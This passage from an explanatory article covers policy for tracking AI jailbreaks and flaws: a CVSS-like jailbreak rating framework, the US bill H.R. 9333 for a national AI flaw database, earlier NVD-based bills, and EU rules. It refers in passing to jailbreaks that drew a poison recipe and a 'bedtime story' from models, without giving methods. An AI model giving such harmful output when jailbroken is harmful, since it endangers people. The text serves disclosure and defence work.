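The framework rates jailbreaks but doesn't name or publish them. If Anthropic and Google each announced a CJS-3 jailbreak, outsiders couldn't tell whether both companies had the same flaw. CVSS scores avoid this problem because they normally accompany a CVE ID. The framework also doesn't notify anyone or record whether a flaw has been fixed. It covers only cyberattacks, so it couldn't rate the poison recipe. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through the bounty platform HackerOne, but that is a private channel to one provider.

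Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had since proposed a system similar to that of Anthropic and its partners, modelled on CVSS.

### Bills and laws on tracking AI flaws

The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a national database of AI flaws. No US law yet requires a vulnerability database to cover them. The bill would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme in consultation with CISA. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST could build a new database or adapt an existing one, and could run it itself or choose a university or research institution to do so.

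The bill defines a flaw almost as FLARE-AI does, but adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or any harm. The bedtime story would easily qualify. NIST would also develop common terms, criteria for including flaws in the database, and norms for when to make them public. It would report to Congress within three years of the bill becoming law.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 unanimously in June 2026. The full House doesn't appear to have voted on it since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

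Earlier bills relied more on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The House Science Committee's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) would have had NIST update the NVD and identify AI vulnerabilities that the database was not suited to. AIP's page on the bill lists no action after the committee approved it that September. The Secure AI Act, a Senate bill from the same U.S. Congress, would have given NIST 180 days to begin adapting the NVD. Neither became law. In April 2026, the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross (2026) was still promoting an update to the NVD. H.R. 9333 later left the choice of database open.

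That flexibility seems wise. The NVD takes its records from the CVE List, so it currently can't record a jailbreak that has no CVE ID. To include one, NIST would need another source of identifiers, and it already can't add its own data to every CVE record it receives. A new database would avoid some of these constraints but would again risk splitting the tracking of flaws across databases.

Mondaq (2026) describes draft provisions in the annual US defence bill, released in May 2026, for a central programme to track and repair AI vulnerabilities and incidents at the Department of Defense. The House Armed Services Committee was due to consider the bill on 4 June.

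Article 73 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The Cyber Resilience Act, also an EU law, requires software makers to have a process for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Neither appears to require a public database of flaws in AI models. Under Article 73, the maker of an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency might have to tell a regulator that an error had led to someone's death, but it wouldn't have to publish a flaw that hadn't yet hurt anyone.
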